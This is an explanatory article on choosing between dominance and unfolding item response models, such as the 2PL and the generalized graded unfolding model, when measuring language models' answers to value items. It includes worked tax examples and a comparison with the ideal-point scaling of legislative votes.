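# Unfolding and dominance item response models for the values of language models

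## Value items and the two ways of answering them

Item response theory is a family of statistical methods for estimating a respondent's position on a scale from their answers to individual questions. Psychologists and educational testers developed it to measure things like people's arithmetic ability or attitudes to war. Researchers now also apply it to large language models, treating each one as a respondent. When the questions are about values, the tester has to choose between two kinds of item response model. In a dominance model, agreement with a statement only rises, or only falls, as the respondent's position moves along the scale. In an unfolding model, agreement is highest where the statement matches the respondent's position and falls as the respondent moves away from that point in either direction.

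### Three statements about taxes

Take a scale of support for taxation, with no taxes at the low end and very heavy taxes at the high end, and put three statements on it. Three respondents who answer exactly in line with their positions would give these answers:

| Respondent | "Taxes should be abolished" | "Taxes should stay about where they are" | "Taxes should double" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants no taxes | agree | disagree | disagree |
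| Is content with taxes as they are | disagree | agree | disagree |
| Wants much higher taxes | disagree | disagree | agree |

Respondents at both ends of the scale disagree with the middle statement, and their recorded answers are identical even though their reasons are opposite. A respondent who wants no taxes disagrees from below, because the proposed taxes are too high, while one who wants much higher taxes disagrees from above, because they are too low.

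Andrich (1995), in *Hyperbolic Cosine Latent Trait Models for Unfolding Direct Responses and Pairwise Preferences*, uses the statement "I think capital punishment is necessary but I wish it were not," which both strong opponents and strong supporters of the death penalty reject. Andrich therefore splits the observed "disagree" into two hidden answers, one from people below the statement on the scale and one from people above it, with "agree" in between. A single answer to such a statement can't locate a person on the scale, because two different positions give the same chance of agreeing, so other items are needed. For example, someone who rejects "taxes should stay about where they are" could be at either end of the scale, but if they also reject "taxes should double", the high end becomes unlikely.

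Psychometricians call the respondent's place on the scale its latent position and write it θ. It is latent because testers infer it from answers and can't observe it directly. A value item is a statement or question whose answer expresses a value or attitude, and it usually has no correct answer. The item response function is the curve that gives the probability of an answer at each latent position. Discrimination is how sharply the answer changes with latent position. Dominance and unfolding models fit different curves to the same answers, so they can give different estimates of an item's discrimination.

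Arithmetic questions don't raise this problem, because being better at multiplication never makes someone less likely to work out 17 × 24. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026), which applies item response theory to language models that mark short answers, starts from the simplest model of this kind, in which the chance of a correct response depends only on the responder's ability minus the item's difficulty. More flexible models give each item its own discrimination, so that some items carry more information than others. In all of these models, the chance of a correct response rises with ability.

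The psychologist Clyde Coombs explained the contrast by how an item divides the scale, in a passage that Verhelst and Verstralen (1993) quote at length in *A Stochastic Unfolding Model Derived from the Partial Credit Model*. An item with a right and a wrong answer divides the scale into two parts, with people who fail it on one side and people who pass it on the other, while an item that people endorse or reject divides it into three, with endorsers in the middle and rejecters at both ends.

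Someone who wants taxes to triple could also reject "taxes should double", a statement at the high end of the tax scale. But if no respondent holds that view, the data won't show agreement falling again past the peak, and the item will behave just like an arithmetic question. The two kinds of model therefore differ mainly on intermediate items, meaning statements that fall within the range of the respondents' views.

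### Thurstone, Likert and Coombs

Unfolding is the older of the two ideas in attitude measurement. *Attitudes Can Be Measured* (Thurstone, 1928) describes a procedure that starts with two or three hundred judges. They set aside their own opinions and sort eighty to a hundred statements into eleven piles, from the most strongly affirmative to the most strongly negative. A statement's scale value is the point below which half of the judges place it. The tester then picks about twenty-five evenly spaced statements and asks respondents to mark every one they agree with. A respondent's score is the average scale value of the marked statements. If the three tax statements had scale values of 0, 5 and 10, the three respondents in the table would score 0, 5 and 10, which is the right order.

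Thurstone's running example was a scale from pacifism to militarism. He expected a person with pacifist leanings to endorse a range of statements around their own view, and to reject both the militaristic statements and most of those that were too extremely pacifist. He wanted neutral statements in the set and warned that without them the scale might break in two.

Thurstone also proposed a check on each item that amounts to looking for a peak in endorsement. In a made-up example, 260 readers endorse a statement with a value of 4 on a scale of pacifism. The share of those readers who endorse any other statement should fall as its distance from 4 grows, and very few should endorse one at 8. If many do, something besides pacifism is affecting the answers and the statement should be dropped. Sparks (2023) points out in *A Conjoint Unfolding IRT Model Framework for the Analysis of Preference*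 that Thurstone never formally stated the assumption that people agree with statements near their own position, but that his method of analysis depends on it.

Rensis Likert's 1932 method dropped the judges, and most questionnaires still follow it. Respondents rate each statement from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The tester converts the ratings to numbers, reverses the scores for statements worded in the opposite direction, and adds them up. Drasgow, Chernyshenko and Stark (2010), in *75 Years After Likert*, trace the dominance assumption in rating-scale research to this approach. The assumption is that a person high on the trait should answer positively with high probability.

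The table shows what happens when a summed score includes an intermediate item. If every answer that favours more tax earns one point, disagreeing with "taxes should be abolished" earns a point and so does agreeing with "taxes should double". On those two items alone, the respondents score 0, 1 and 2, in the right order. If agreeing with the middle statement also earns a point, the scores become 0, 2 and 2, and the person who is content with current taxes ties with the person who wants much higher ones. If disagreeing with it earns the point instead, the scores are 1, 1 and 3, and the person who is content ties with the respondent at the other end. Neither way of scoring the item separates all three respondents, so a tester who sums ratings has good reason to drop it and keep the statements at the ends.

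Over time this habit shaped what questionnaires contain. *Developing Ideal Intermediate Personality Items for the Ideal Point Model* blames the rise of Likert-type scales for the neglect of intermediate items. Its authors gave personality scales that included such items to a sample of students and a sample of online workers. The answers fitted an unfolding model satisfactorily and did not fit a dominance model. ("Ideal-point model" is psychology's other name for an unfolding model. Political scientists use the same phrase for methods of scaling votes whose curves often only rise.)

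The name "unfolding" comes from Coombs, who described the technique in 1950 and developed it in a 1964 book. The scale is like a strip of paper folded at the respondent's own position, so that statements on the two sides lie on top of each other and only their distance from the fold is visible. The analyst sees answers in this folded form and has to recover the flat strip. Preferences can fold in the same way. Sparks retells an example by the psychometrician J. Douglas Carroll in which people rate cups of tea, and someone who likes half a teaspoon of sugar gives low ratings to both the unsweetened cup and the cup with a full teaspoon. The tea also varies in temperature, so a low rating may have nothing to do with sugar. Answers to attitude statements can also depend on something other than the trait being measured, which Thurstone's check on irrelevant items was meant to detect.

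Coombs worked without probabilities, and Andrich notes that this kind of analysis becomes extremely complex with more than four items. Later researchers replaced the strict rule with a smooth, single-peaked curve. Verhelst and Verstralen derived theirs by treating each rejection as one of two hidden answers, much as Andrich did, and fitted the model to two sets of human data. It failed the overall test of fit on five statements about nuclear energy, even after they removed one troublesome statement. It passed easily on ten statements about traffic and the environment, put to two samples of 300 people. But ten yes-or-no items allow 1,024 patterns of answers, and 300 people leave most of them empty, so the test is weak and the pass is limited evidence that the model fits.

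*The Graded Unfolding Model* (Roberts and Laughlin, 1996) extended the approach to answers in several ordered categories, such as degrees of agreement. According to Sparks, its successor, the generalized graded unfolding model, is the most popular unfolding model today.

Drasgow and his co-authors think the field made a mistake in 1932, and the full title of their article ends with "Thurstone Was Right!" They hold that the probability of endorsing a statement depends on how near it is to the person's standing on the trait. Some of the evidence for their view is less decisive than the title. Stark, Chernyshenko and colleagues (2006), in *Item Responding in Personality Assessment*, fitted two unfolding and two dominance models to answers from the Sixteen Personality Factor Questionnaire, a standard personality test. The unfolding models fitted as well or better. They explain that an unfolding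 model can produce a rising curve when the data require one, but can also produce other shapes. That makes it a safe choice, but it also means that a good fit alone doesn't show that anyone disagreed with a statement because their standing on the trait was above the statement's position.

### Language models as respondents

All of this evidence comes from people. When language models are the respondents, each model's latent position summarizes the answers it gives under a particular prompt, so nobody has to decide whether the model believes anything. Thurstone similarly argued that even if people are lying, the scale measures the attitude they are trying to make others believe they have.

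The summary is only useful if the answers are consistent with one another, and language models' answers may not be. *Probable but Not Valid (2026)* cites earlier findings that the models' survey answers depend strongly on the order and labelling of the options, and that correcting for this pushes the answers toward an even spread. Language models also react to changes of wording that don't affect human answers. If swapping the labels turns an "agree" into a "disagree", neither an unfolding nor a dominance curve describes the change, because the latent position didn't cause it.

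The same paper cites low variance in language models' answers to the World Values Survey, a long-running international questionnaire, and a bias that varies by topic. Low variance makes it especially hard to compare dominance and unfolding models. If every language model in the sample favors somewhat higher taxes, then any disagreement with "taxes should stay about where they are" comes from that side. The answers then cover only one side of the peak in the unfolding model's response curve, and a dominance model will fit that side well enough.

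There may also be few respondents. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models (2026)* warns that item estimates based on tens or hundreds of distinct language models can be much less precise than estimates from large human samples. That paper covers benchmark questions with right answers, but the shortage of respondents applies equally to value items.

*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences (2026)* describes how researchers in ability testing already treat language models as respondents and benchmark questions as items, and use item response theory partly to compress benchmark suites. A question that every model gets right doesn't help rank them, so it can be dropped to shorten the test. Testers of values would also like to keep only the few items that separate language models well.

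An item that separates respondents is no use if it measures the wrong thing. Lim, Song and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Psychometric Item Validation Using Virtual Respondents with Trait-Response Mediators*. The same trait can lead to different answers because of other factors, which they call mediators. They use language models to simulate respondents with many different mediators, and select the items whose answers stay correlated with the intended trait across them. Their tests include items based on Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values.

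Selecting items by correlation, however, can implicitly introduce the dominance assumption. If the correlation is linear, an intermediate item can fail no matter how well it works. In the tax table, with the three respondents evenly spaced, the linear correlation between position and agreement with the middle statement is zero, even though that statement perfectly separates the middle respondent from the other two.

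For value items given to language models, we need to know whether a dominance or an unfolding model fits the answers better, and which items a tester would keep under each. No published study appears to have fitted both to the same language model answers, so human data and mathematics can provide only part of the answer. The practical difference is clearest for an item like "taxes should stay about where they are". A tester using a dominance model would probably drop it early, while one using an unfolding model might keep it as the best item for identifying language models with moderate positions.

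## The two-parameter logistic and graded unfolding models, step by step

Alzarouni and De Ayala explain in *Assessing Model Fit of the GGUM* that under a dominance model, the answer reflects how far a person's opinion exceeds the sentiment in the statement. A dominance formula therefore uses the signed difference between the person's position and the statement's, while the standard unfolding formula uses only the size of that difference.

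Both formulas are easiest to read in log-odds. The odds of agreeing are the probability of agreeing divided by the probability of disagreeing, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 0.50, log-odds of 2 mean 0.88, and log-odds of −2 mean 0.12.

### The two-parameter logistic model

The two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL, is the standard dominance model for items with two possible answers. Its formula is

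P(agree) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

In log-odds this is a straight line:

log-odds of agreeing = a(θ − b)

The parameter b is the item's difficulty, a term from ability testing. It is the value of θ at which a respondent is equally likely to agree and disagree. The parameter a is the item's discrimination, the change in the log-odds of agreeing for each unit of θ. The unit is arbitrary, so analysts usually set the average respondent at 0 and the standard deviation at 1.

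Suppose the item "taxes should double" has a = 2 and b = 1 on the scale of support for taxation. A respondent at θ = 0 agrees with probability 0.12, one at θ = 1 with probability 0.50 and one at θ = 2 with probability 0.88. If a were only 0.5, those probabilities would be 0.38, 0.50 and 0.62, and we would learn much less from an answer about where the respondent stands. An item like "taxes should be abolished" would have a negative a, because agreement with it falls as support for taxation rises.

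The log-odds keep increasing at the same rate however far θ rises above b, so no choice of a and b can make the curve change direction.

### More than two answers

Many value items offer several ordered answers, such as "disagree", "neither" and "agree". The generalized partial credit model, or GPCM, handles these by applying the 2PL to each step from one answer to the next. As *Using a Mixed IRT Model to Assess the Scale Usage* explains, each item has one discrimination parameter and a threshold for every pair of adjacent categories. If the answers are numbered from 0 to m, then

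log-odds of answering x rather than x − 1 = a(θ − b_x)

To get the probabilities, give answer 0 a weight of 1. Give every other answer x the weight

W(x) = exp[a(θ − b₁) + a(θ − b₂) + … + a(θ − b_x)]

and divide each weight by the sum of all of them. With only two answers there is a single step, and the GPCM is just the 2PL.

An item has three answers, with a = 1, b₁ = −1 and b₂ = 1. At θ = 0 the weights are 1, 2.72 and 1, so the probabilities of "disagree", "neither" and "agree" are 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. At θ = 3 the probability of "neither" drops to 0.12 and that of "agree" rises to 0.88. At θ = −3 the probability of "neither" is again 0.12, but that of "disagree" is 0.88.

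The probability of the middle answer therefore has a peak, even though the GPCM is a dominance model and a respondent's average answer only rises with θ. *A hyperbolic cosine latent trait model for unfolding dichotomous single-stimulus responses* uses this peak to build an unfolding model from a dominance model. The middle answer becomes "agree", and the answers on either side become two hidden kinds of "disagree", which the questionnaire records as one.

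The peak is possible because two different answers are recorded as one. Lee and Jo (2026), in *Microstate Response Model*, prove a general version of this for models in which each observed answer pools one or more hidden reasons and each reason has an exponential weight like those in the GPCM. The probability of an answer can peak only if there are at least two hidden reasons for giving the opposite answer. With only one reason for disagreeing, the slope of the log-odds of agreeing can't decrease as θ rises, so a curve that has begun to rise can never turn down.

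### Folding four answers into two

The generalized graded unfolding model, or GGUM, applies this idea to items with any number of ordered answers. In *A General Item Response Theory Model for Unfolding Unidimensional Polytomous Responses*, Roberts, Donoghue and Laughlin (2000) developed it from earlier unfolding models by letting each item have its own discrimination and thresholds. They illustrated it with data on students' attitudes to abortion.

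The GGUM splits agreement as well as disagreement. An item with two observed answers therefore has four hidden ones, which psychometricians call subjective answers. For "taxes should stay about where they are", they are:

- disagree from below: the respondent wants much lower taxes
- agree from below: the respondent would like slightly lower taxes but accepts the statement
- agree from above: the respondent would like slightly higher taxes but accepts the statement
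- disagree from above: the respondent wants much higher taxes

These four answers are in order along the scale, so a GPCM can describe them. They are a device for building the curve, and a good fit wouldn't show that a person or a language model distinguishes between them.

Let δ be the location of the statement on the scale and let x = θ − δ, so that x is negative for respondents below the statement and positive for those above it. Four answers have three steps between them. The GGUM places the steps symmetrically around the statement, at x = τ, x = 0 and x = −τ, where τ is usually negative. Writing α for the discrimination, the GPCM gives these weights:

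| Subjective answer | Weight | Observed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Disagree from below | 1 | disagree |
| Agree from below | exp(α(x − τ)) | agree |
| Agree from above | exp(α(2x − τ)) | agree |
| Disagree from above | exp(3αx) | disagree |

The last weight has no τ in it because the thresholds τ, 0 and −τ add up to zero.

Folding means adding up the weights that lead to the same observed answer. The odds of agreeing are the two "agree" weights divided by the two "disagree" weights:

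odds of agreeing = [exp(α(x − τ)) + exp(α(2x − τ))] / [1 + exp(3αx)]

This simplifies with the hyperbolic cosine, cosh(u) = (exp(u) + exp(−u))/2, which has the same value for u and −u. The top of the fraction is exp(−ατ) × exp(3αx/2) × 2cosh(αx/2), and the bottom is exp(3αx/2) × 2cosh(3αx/2). After cancelling and taking logarithms,

log-odds of agreeing = −ατ + ln cosh(αx/2) − ln cosh(3αx/2)

Since cosh(x) = cosh(−x), respondents one unit below the statement and one unit above it have the same chance of agreeing.

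The odds can also be written without cosh:

odds of agreeing = exp(−ατ) / (exp(αx) + exp(−αx) − 1)

The denominator is smallest at x = 0 and grows in both directions, so the curve has a single peak at the statement's location. If we don't split agreement, there are three hidden answers, and folding them gives the same expression without the "− 1".

### A worked item

Suppose the statement "taxes should stay about where they are" has α = 2, δ = 0 and τ = −1. At θ = −1, the four weights are 1, 1, 0.14 and 0.002. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the second row of this table, and the other rows are calculated the same way.

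| θ | Disagree from below | Agree from below | Agree from above | Disagree from above | Observed "agree" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| −1 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The analyst sees only the last column. Respondents at −2 and 2 both agree with probability 0.12, although nearly all the disagreement comes from below at −2 and from above at 2.

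The location δ is the easiest parameter to interpret. It is where the curve peaks, and changing it slides the whole curve along the scale. *Ends Against the Middle* (Duck-Mayr and Montgomery, 2023) calls it the "bliss point".

The threshold τ controls how far respondents can be from δ and still accept the statement. At θ = δ + τ, "disagree from below" and "agree from below" are equally likely, as the row for θ = −1 shows. Observed agreement is slightly above one half there because a few respondents at that position agree from above. In this example, agreement falls to one half about 1.06 units from the statement. With τ = −2 instead of −1, the probabilities at distances of 0, 1, 2 and 3 become 0.98, 0.89, 0.50 and 0.12, so the band of acceptance is about twice as wide.

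Changing τ also raised the peak, from 0.88 to 0.98. The log-odds at the peak are −ατ, so in an item with two answers, changing τ changes both the height and the width of the curve. If τ is zero, even a respondent exactly at the statement's location agrees only half the time. If τ is positive, the peak is below one half, as might happen with a clumsily worded statement that puts off even people who share its view.

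The discrimination α controls how quickly agreement falls with distance from the statement's location, and also affects the height of the peak. With α = 1 and the other two parameters unchanged, agreement is 0.73 at the statement's location, 0.57 one unit away and 0.29 two units away. This curve is lower and much flatter than the one for α = 2. Lei and Rodriguez (2026) complain in *Modeling Ordinal Survey Data with Unfolding Models* that neither α nor the thresholds have a straightforward interpretation. One reason to agree is that both affect the height of the peak.

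An α of 2 in the GGUM therefore doesn't mean quite the same thing as an a of 2 in the 2PL. Lee and Jo call the slope of the log-odds at a given position local discrimination. It equals a at every position for a 2PL item, but for the worked GGUM item it is about 2.04 at θ = −2, 2.22 at θ = −1, 0 at θ = 0 and −2.22 at θ = 1. Even an item with a high α can't separate two respondents who are both very close to its location, because the curve is flat at the top. It separates respondents best on the curve's two slopes.

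### The general formula

The construction is the same with more than two observed answers, but there are more pairs to fold. We number the observed answers from 0, the strongest disagreement, to C, the strongest agreement. Each observed answer has one version from below and one from above, so there are 2(C + 1) subjective answers. For an item with "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree", C is 3 and there are eight subjective answers.

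Let M = 2C + 1, and let T(z) = τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_z, with T(0) = 0. The combined weight of observed answer z is then

N(z) = exp(α[z(θ − δ) − T(z)]) + exp(α[(M − z)(θ − δ) − T(z)])

and its probability is

P(z) = N(z) / [N(0) + N(1) + … + N(C)]

This is the formula in *Estimating the Multidimensional Generalized Graded Unfolding Model with Covariates*, with shorter names for its parts. In N(z), the first exponential is the weight of the answer from below, and the second is the weight of the same answer from above. Both contain the same T(z) because the thresholds are symmetric, so between z and M − z each threshold below the statement cancels with its mirror image above it. Setting C = 1 gives the four weights in the table of subjective answers.

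For example, suppose an item has the answers "disagree", "partly agree" and "fully agree", with α = 2, δ = 0, τ₁ = −2 and τ₂ = −1. At θ = 0, the probability of "fully agree" is 0.88. When θ is 1.5 units from δ in either direction, "partly agree" is the most likely answer, with probability 0.57. At 3 units, "disagree" has probability 0.88. The curve for "partly agree" therefore has two peaks, one on each side of δ.

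*Co-occurring dominance and ideal point processes* notes that if the thresholds are all negative and in order across the categories, each observed answer is the most likely one somewhere on the scale. If we swap the two thresholds in the example, so that τ₁ = −1 and τ₂ = −2, "partly agree" isn't the most likely answer anywhere on the scale.

Duck-Mayr and Montgomery point out that the GGUM has only one more parameter per item than a standard model. For an item with two answers, that means α, δ and τ instead of a and b. For twenty items with six answers each, *Fitting item response unfolding models to Likert-scale data using mirt in R* gives a count that works out to 140 item parameters for the GGUM, while the GPCM needs 120. The same paper describes a restricted version with evenly spaced thresholds, which would need only 60.

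Estimating these parameters well takes many respondents, though. Simulations in an earlier report on the model, *The Generalized Graded Unfolding Model* (Roberts, Donoghue and Laughlin, 1998), showed that accurate item estimates need about 750 respondents, and accurate estimates of respondents' positions need about twenty items with six categories each. A sample of tens or hundreds of language models falls well short of 750.

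### The 2PL as a limit of the GGUM

For respondents far below the statement, x is a large negative number, and hardly any of them agree or disagree from above. In the log-odds formula, ln cosh(u) is close to |u| − ln 2 when u is far from zero. The two cosh terms then come to αx, and so

log-odds of agreeing ≈ α(θ − (δ + τ))

This is a 2PL with a = α and b = δ + τ. Far above the statement, the curve is the mirror image, a falling 2PL with a = −α and b = δ − τ. For items with several answers, the lower side of the GGUM is, by the same argument, a GPCM with thresholds δ + τ₁, δ + τ₂ and so on.

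For the worked item, the matching 2PL has a = 2 and b = −1:

| θ | GGUM (α = 2, δ = 0, τ = −1) | 2PL (a = 2, b = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| −2 | 0.121 | 0.119 |
| −1 | 0.531 | 0.500 |
| 0 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| 1 | 0.531 | 0.982 |
| 2 | 0.121 | 0.998 |

For any α and τ, the two curves are close below the statement's location and equal at it. Above it, the 2PL probability of agreeing keeps rising toward 1, while the GGUM probability falls toward 0. If y = exp(α(θ − δ)), the odds of agreeing under the GGUM are the odds under the matching 2PL divided by 1 − y + y². Below the statement's location, y lies between 0 and 1, so the divisor lies between 3/4 and 1. The GGUM odds are therefore at most a third higher than the 2PL odds, and the probabilities differ by at most about seven percentage points. In the worked item, the largest gap there is about five points.

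In practice the gap would be even smaller, because an analyst fitting a 2PL would choose the a and b that best matched the answers. A 2PL can therefore describe the answers to a moderate statement well when every language model in the sample is on the same side of it.

The 2PL is safer for extreme items. Suppose "taxes should double" follows a GGUM with α = 2, δ = 4 and τ = −3, and all respondents have θ between −2 and 2. The matching 2PL has b = 1, and its probabilities differ from the GGUM's by at most 0.2 percentage points in that range. Under the GGUM, the probability of agreement doesn't fall back to one half until about θ = 7, so a tester would need respondents seven standard deviations above the average to see the fall.

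The answers to such an item also don't determine its location, δ. With δ = 5 and τ = −4, the sum δ + τ is still 1, and the probability of agreement at θ = 2 is 0.881 instead of 0.883. No realistic amount of data would distinguish these two sets of parameters. An analyst who fits a GGUM to an extreme item should therefore be suspicious of the estimate of δ, even if δ + τ is well estimated.

Duck-Mayr and Montgomery use the same limit when they say that the GGUM can handle items with rising curves by estimating an extreme δ. Their example is a statement that all undocumented immigrants living in the United States should be required to return to their home country. They contrast it with "I am fine with the current level of enforcement of U.S. immigration laws," which people can reject because they want either stricter or looser enforcement.

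A related model for votes, from *A Novel Class of Unfolding Models for Binary Preference Data* (Lei and Rodriguez, 2023), has the same property. It gives each vote one "yes" position between two "no" positions. If one "no" position moves infinitely far away, only one reason for voting no is left, and the curve only rises or only falls.

The GGUM is thus the more flexible model in theory, because it can approximate a dominance curve as closely as we like, while the 2PL cannot produce a single-peaked curve. *Can the Generalized Graded Unfolding Model Fit Dominance Responses?* (2025) also notes the GGUM's greater theoretical flexibility when comparing it with the GPCM.

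### What the GGUM can't fit

Lei and Rodriguez (2026) object to two of the GGUM's restrictions. One is that agreement must be symmetric around an item's location δ, which they think is unlikely to hold exactly in practice. If "taxes should stay about where they are" has δ = 0, then respondents at −1 and 1 must agree with it equally often. But people who want lower taxes might tolerate the current level much better than people who want higher taxes do, or the other way round.

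Their 2023 voting model shows what relaxing it involves. With suitable assumptions about random error, the probability of a "yes" is

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a₁(θ − d₁)) + exp(a₂(θ − d₂)))

where a₁ and a₂ are positive. The first exponential stands for opposition from below and the second for opposition from above, and each side has its own slope and its own position. If we write the GGUM for two answers in the same way, both slopes are α, the positions are δ + τ and δ − τ, and the bottom of the fraction has an extra term, −exp(ατ). Lei and Rodriguez describe the constraint that the GGUM places on the two slopes as "somewhat arbitrary".

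The GGUM assumes a symmetric peak, so a poor fit isn't necessarily evidence for a dominance model. The GGUM could fit poorly because the peak is lopsided, and agreement would still fall on both sides of it, which a dominance model doesn't allow.

Their other objection is that in the GGUM, the probability of the strongest disagreement always approaches 1 as θ goes to either extreme. This suits "taxes should stay about where they are", but not "taxes should change from their current level". Respondents at both ends agree with the second statement, some because they want lower taxes and some because they want higher ones, while people in the middle disagree. The probability of agreement therefore dips in the middle, whereas the GGUM can only produce a peak. In Lee and Jo's terms, a dip needs at least two hidden reasons for agreeing. The GGUM has two, but it ties them to positions just below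 and just above the statement, between the two kinds of disagreement.

An analyst who spots the problem beforehand can fix it by reversing the coding, so that "disagree" counts as "agree" for that item. Lei and Rodriguez object that the GGUM can't do this automatically, so an analyst who doesn't notice can get different estimates of the respondents' positions from a statement and its negation, even when everyone answers both consistently. Their alternative, the ordinal probit unfolding model, allows lopsided curves and can estimate the direction of the coding from the data. Their graphs are easy to misread because they plot the probability of answering at or below a given level of agreement, so a GGUM item appears as a dip at its location, where agreement peaks.

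The direction of a value item's wording therefore matters in the GGUM. The model can use a statement in favor of the middle position as it stands, but a statement against the middle position needs reverse coding first. In a 2PL, reverse coding only changes the sign of a.

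## What political ideal-point scaling assumes

In political science, an ideal point is the policy position a voter likes best. It is the voter's θ, usually on a left-right scale. Most political ideal-point scaling doesn't use single-peaked curves, even though psychologists call unfolding models "ideal-point models". The standard methods assume that a vote is a choice between two alternatives and that the voter picks the one nearer to their ideal point, which leads to a curve like the 2PL's.

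The data are a table of recorded votes, or roll calls, with a row for each legislator and a column for each vote. Standard methods such as W-NOMINATE and IDEAL use only this table, not the content of the proposals (Chumacero 2026, *Building an Archetype*), so researchers can scale thousands of votes without reading the bills.

### A choice between two alternatives

Clinton and Jackman (2009) set out the model behind IDEAL. Each vote offers a "yea" position and a "nay" position on the scale, which we can call y and n. A legislator's utility, meaning how much they like an outcome, falls with the square of its distance from θ:

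utility of yea = −(θ − y)² + random noise

utility of nay = −(θ − n)² + random noise

The legislator votes yea if the first utility is larger. Leaving out the noise, the difference between the two is

−(θ − y)² + (θ − n)² = 2(y − n)(θ − (y + n)/2)

Expanding the squares gives −θ² from one and +θ² from the other, which cancel and leave a linear function of θ. This function has the same form as the 2PL's a(θ − b), with a = 2(y − n) and b = (y + n)/2. If the difference between the two noise terms follows a logistic distribution, the model is exactly the 2PL.

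In *Analysis of Roll Call Data via Bayesian Simulation*, Jackman (2001) assumes normal noise instead, which gives a curve of almost the same shape. He describes the model's link to the two-parameter model of educational testing as well known. In *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004) used this model to build a general estimation method for legislatures of any size. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2004) posted on his blog a message from one of the three, who liked the link because so much was already known about the educational model.

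Suppose y = 0.5 and n = −0.5. The difference in utility is then 2θ, and with logistic noise the probability of a yea vote is 0.12 at θ = −1, 0.50 at θ = 0 and 0.88 at θ = 1. A voter at θ = 5 is almost certain to vote yea. They may strongly dislike the yea position, which is 4.5 units away, but they dislike the nay position more because it is 5.5 units away.

The parameters also mean something different here. The difficulty b is the midpoint between the two alternatives, not the location of the bill. In the example, b is 0 and the bill is at 0.5. The discrimination a depends on how far apart the alternatives are, so a vote on a bill that barely changes the law will discriminate poorly, even if legislators understand the bill fully and vote sincerely.

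This result doesn't depend on squaring the distances. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery explain that single-peaked preferences produce a curve that only rises or only falls whenever the voter chooses between two options and the utility function is concave, meaning that each further step away from the ideal point lowers utility at least as much as the step before. Once a voter is to the right of both options, the left-hand one is farther away, so moving further right lowers its utility at least as fast as the other's, and the right-hand option keeps its advantage.

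### NOMINATE's bell-shaped utility

NOMINATE is a family of scaling methods that Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal introduced in 1985 and that researchers have since applied to language models. It also assumes two alternatives for each vote, but its utility function is bell-shaped (Gaussian). *The Structure of Utility in Spatial Models of Voting* (Carroll, Lewis and colleagues, 2012), which Poole and Rosenthal co-wrote, reports that researchers most commonly assume a quadratic or Gaussian function, and that they usually assume the shape instead of estimating it.

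A bell curve is concave only near its center. Farther out it flattens, so a voter who is very far from both alternatives gets close to zero utility from either and barely cares which one wins. To see the effect, keep y = 0.5 and n = −0.5 and let the utility of an outcome at distance d be 4 × exp(−d²/2), again with logistic noise:

| θ | P(yea), quadratic utility | P(yea), bell-shaped utility |
|---|---|---|
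| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The bell-shaped version is therefore not strictly a dominance model, because support peaks near θ = 1 and then declines. But it declines only toward one half, because however far past the peak a voter is, the yea position is still closer than the nay position. Under the GGUM, support for a statement falls toward zero.

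The bend is easy to see in this example because of the bell's height and width, but in real data it is usually slight. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery (2021), in their *Online Appendix*, compared NOMINATE curves with GGUM curves for particular votes in Congress. For two spending bills that both the left and the right opposed, the NOMINATE curves went in only one direction across the range of legislators. For a resolution on a two-state solution to the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, the NOMINATE curve bent a little. They object that near-indifference poorly describes legislators who publicly explain why they strongly oppose a bill.

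### Two ways of saying no

Now suppose that a respondent can reject a statement in favor of either of two positions. Put agreement at 0, rejection from below at −2 and rejection from above at 2, and keep the quadratic utility. Lei and Rodriguez give each of the three options its own random noise. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which is the standard assumption in models of choice among several options, then the probability of each option is proportional to the exponential of its utility. The probability of agreeing is

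P(agree) = exp(−θ²) / [exp(−θ²) + exp(−(θ + 2)²) + exp(−(θ − 2)²)]

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(−θ²) gives

P(agree) = 1 / (1 + exp(−4θ − 4) + exp(4θ − 4))

| θ | Yes at 0.5, no at −0.5 | Yes at 0, no at −2 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| −1 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Respondents in both columns have the same single-peaked preferences. The curves differ in shape because "no" has a single location in one column and a location on each side of "yes" in the other. The choice between a dominance and an unfolding model therefore depends on the question as well as the respondents.

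A bill normally resembles the two-alternative case, because if it fails, the existing law stays in force. A legislator who wants taxes to triple should vote for a bill to double them, since the only alternative is to leave them where they are. But the same legislator could reject the statement "taxes should double" in a questionnaire, because disagreeing doesn't commit them to current taxes. Most value items are statements with no stated alternative. If a tester instead asked, "Should taxes double or stay where they are?", the mathematics would predict a dominance curve for respondents with quadratic utility, even if their views hadn't changed.

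Votes don't always fit the two-alternative description, though. Lei and Rodriguez's model has two "no" positions, which they interpret as the status quo and a more extreme policy that some legislators would prefer to the proposal. Legislators who hold out for the more extreme policy vote no alongside those who want no change.

Judges often have more than two options. An earlier draft of Duck-Mayr and Montgomery describes *Paroline v. United States*, a 2014 Supreme Court case about how much restitution a man convicted of possessing child abuse images owed to one victim. The majority held that he should pay for the share of her losses that he had caused. Justice Sotomayor dissented because she thought he should pay for all of them, and Chief Justice Roberts, joined by Justices Scalia and Thomas, dissented because he thought the man should pay nothing. All four votes are recorded as dissents,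 although Sotomayor and the other three disagreed with each other more than with the majority.

### Votes where both ends oppose the middle

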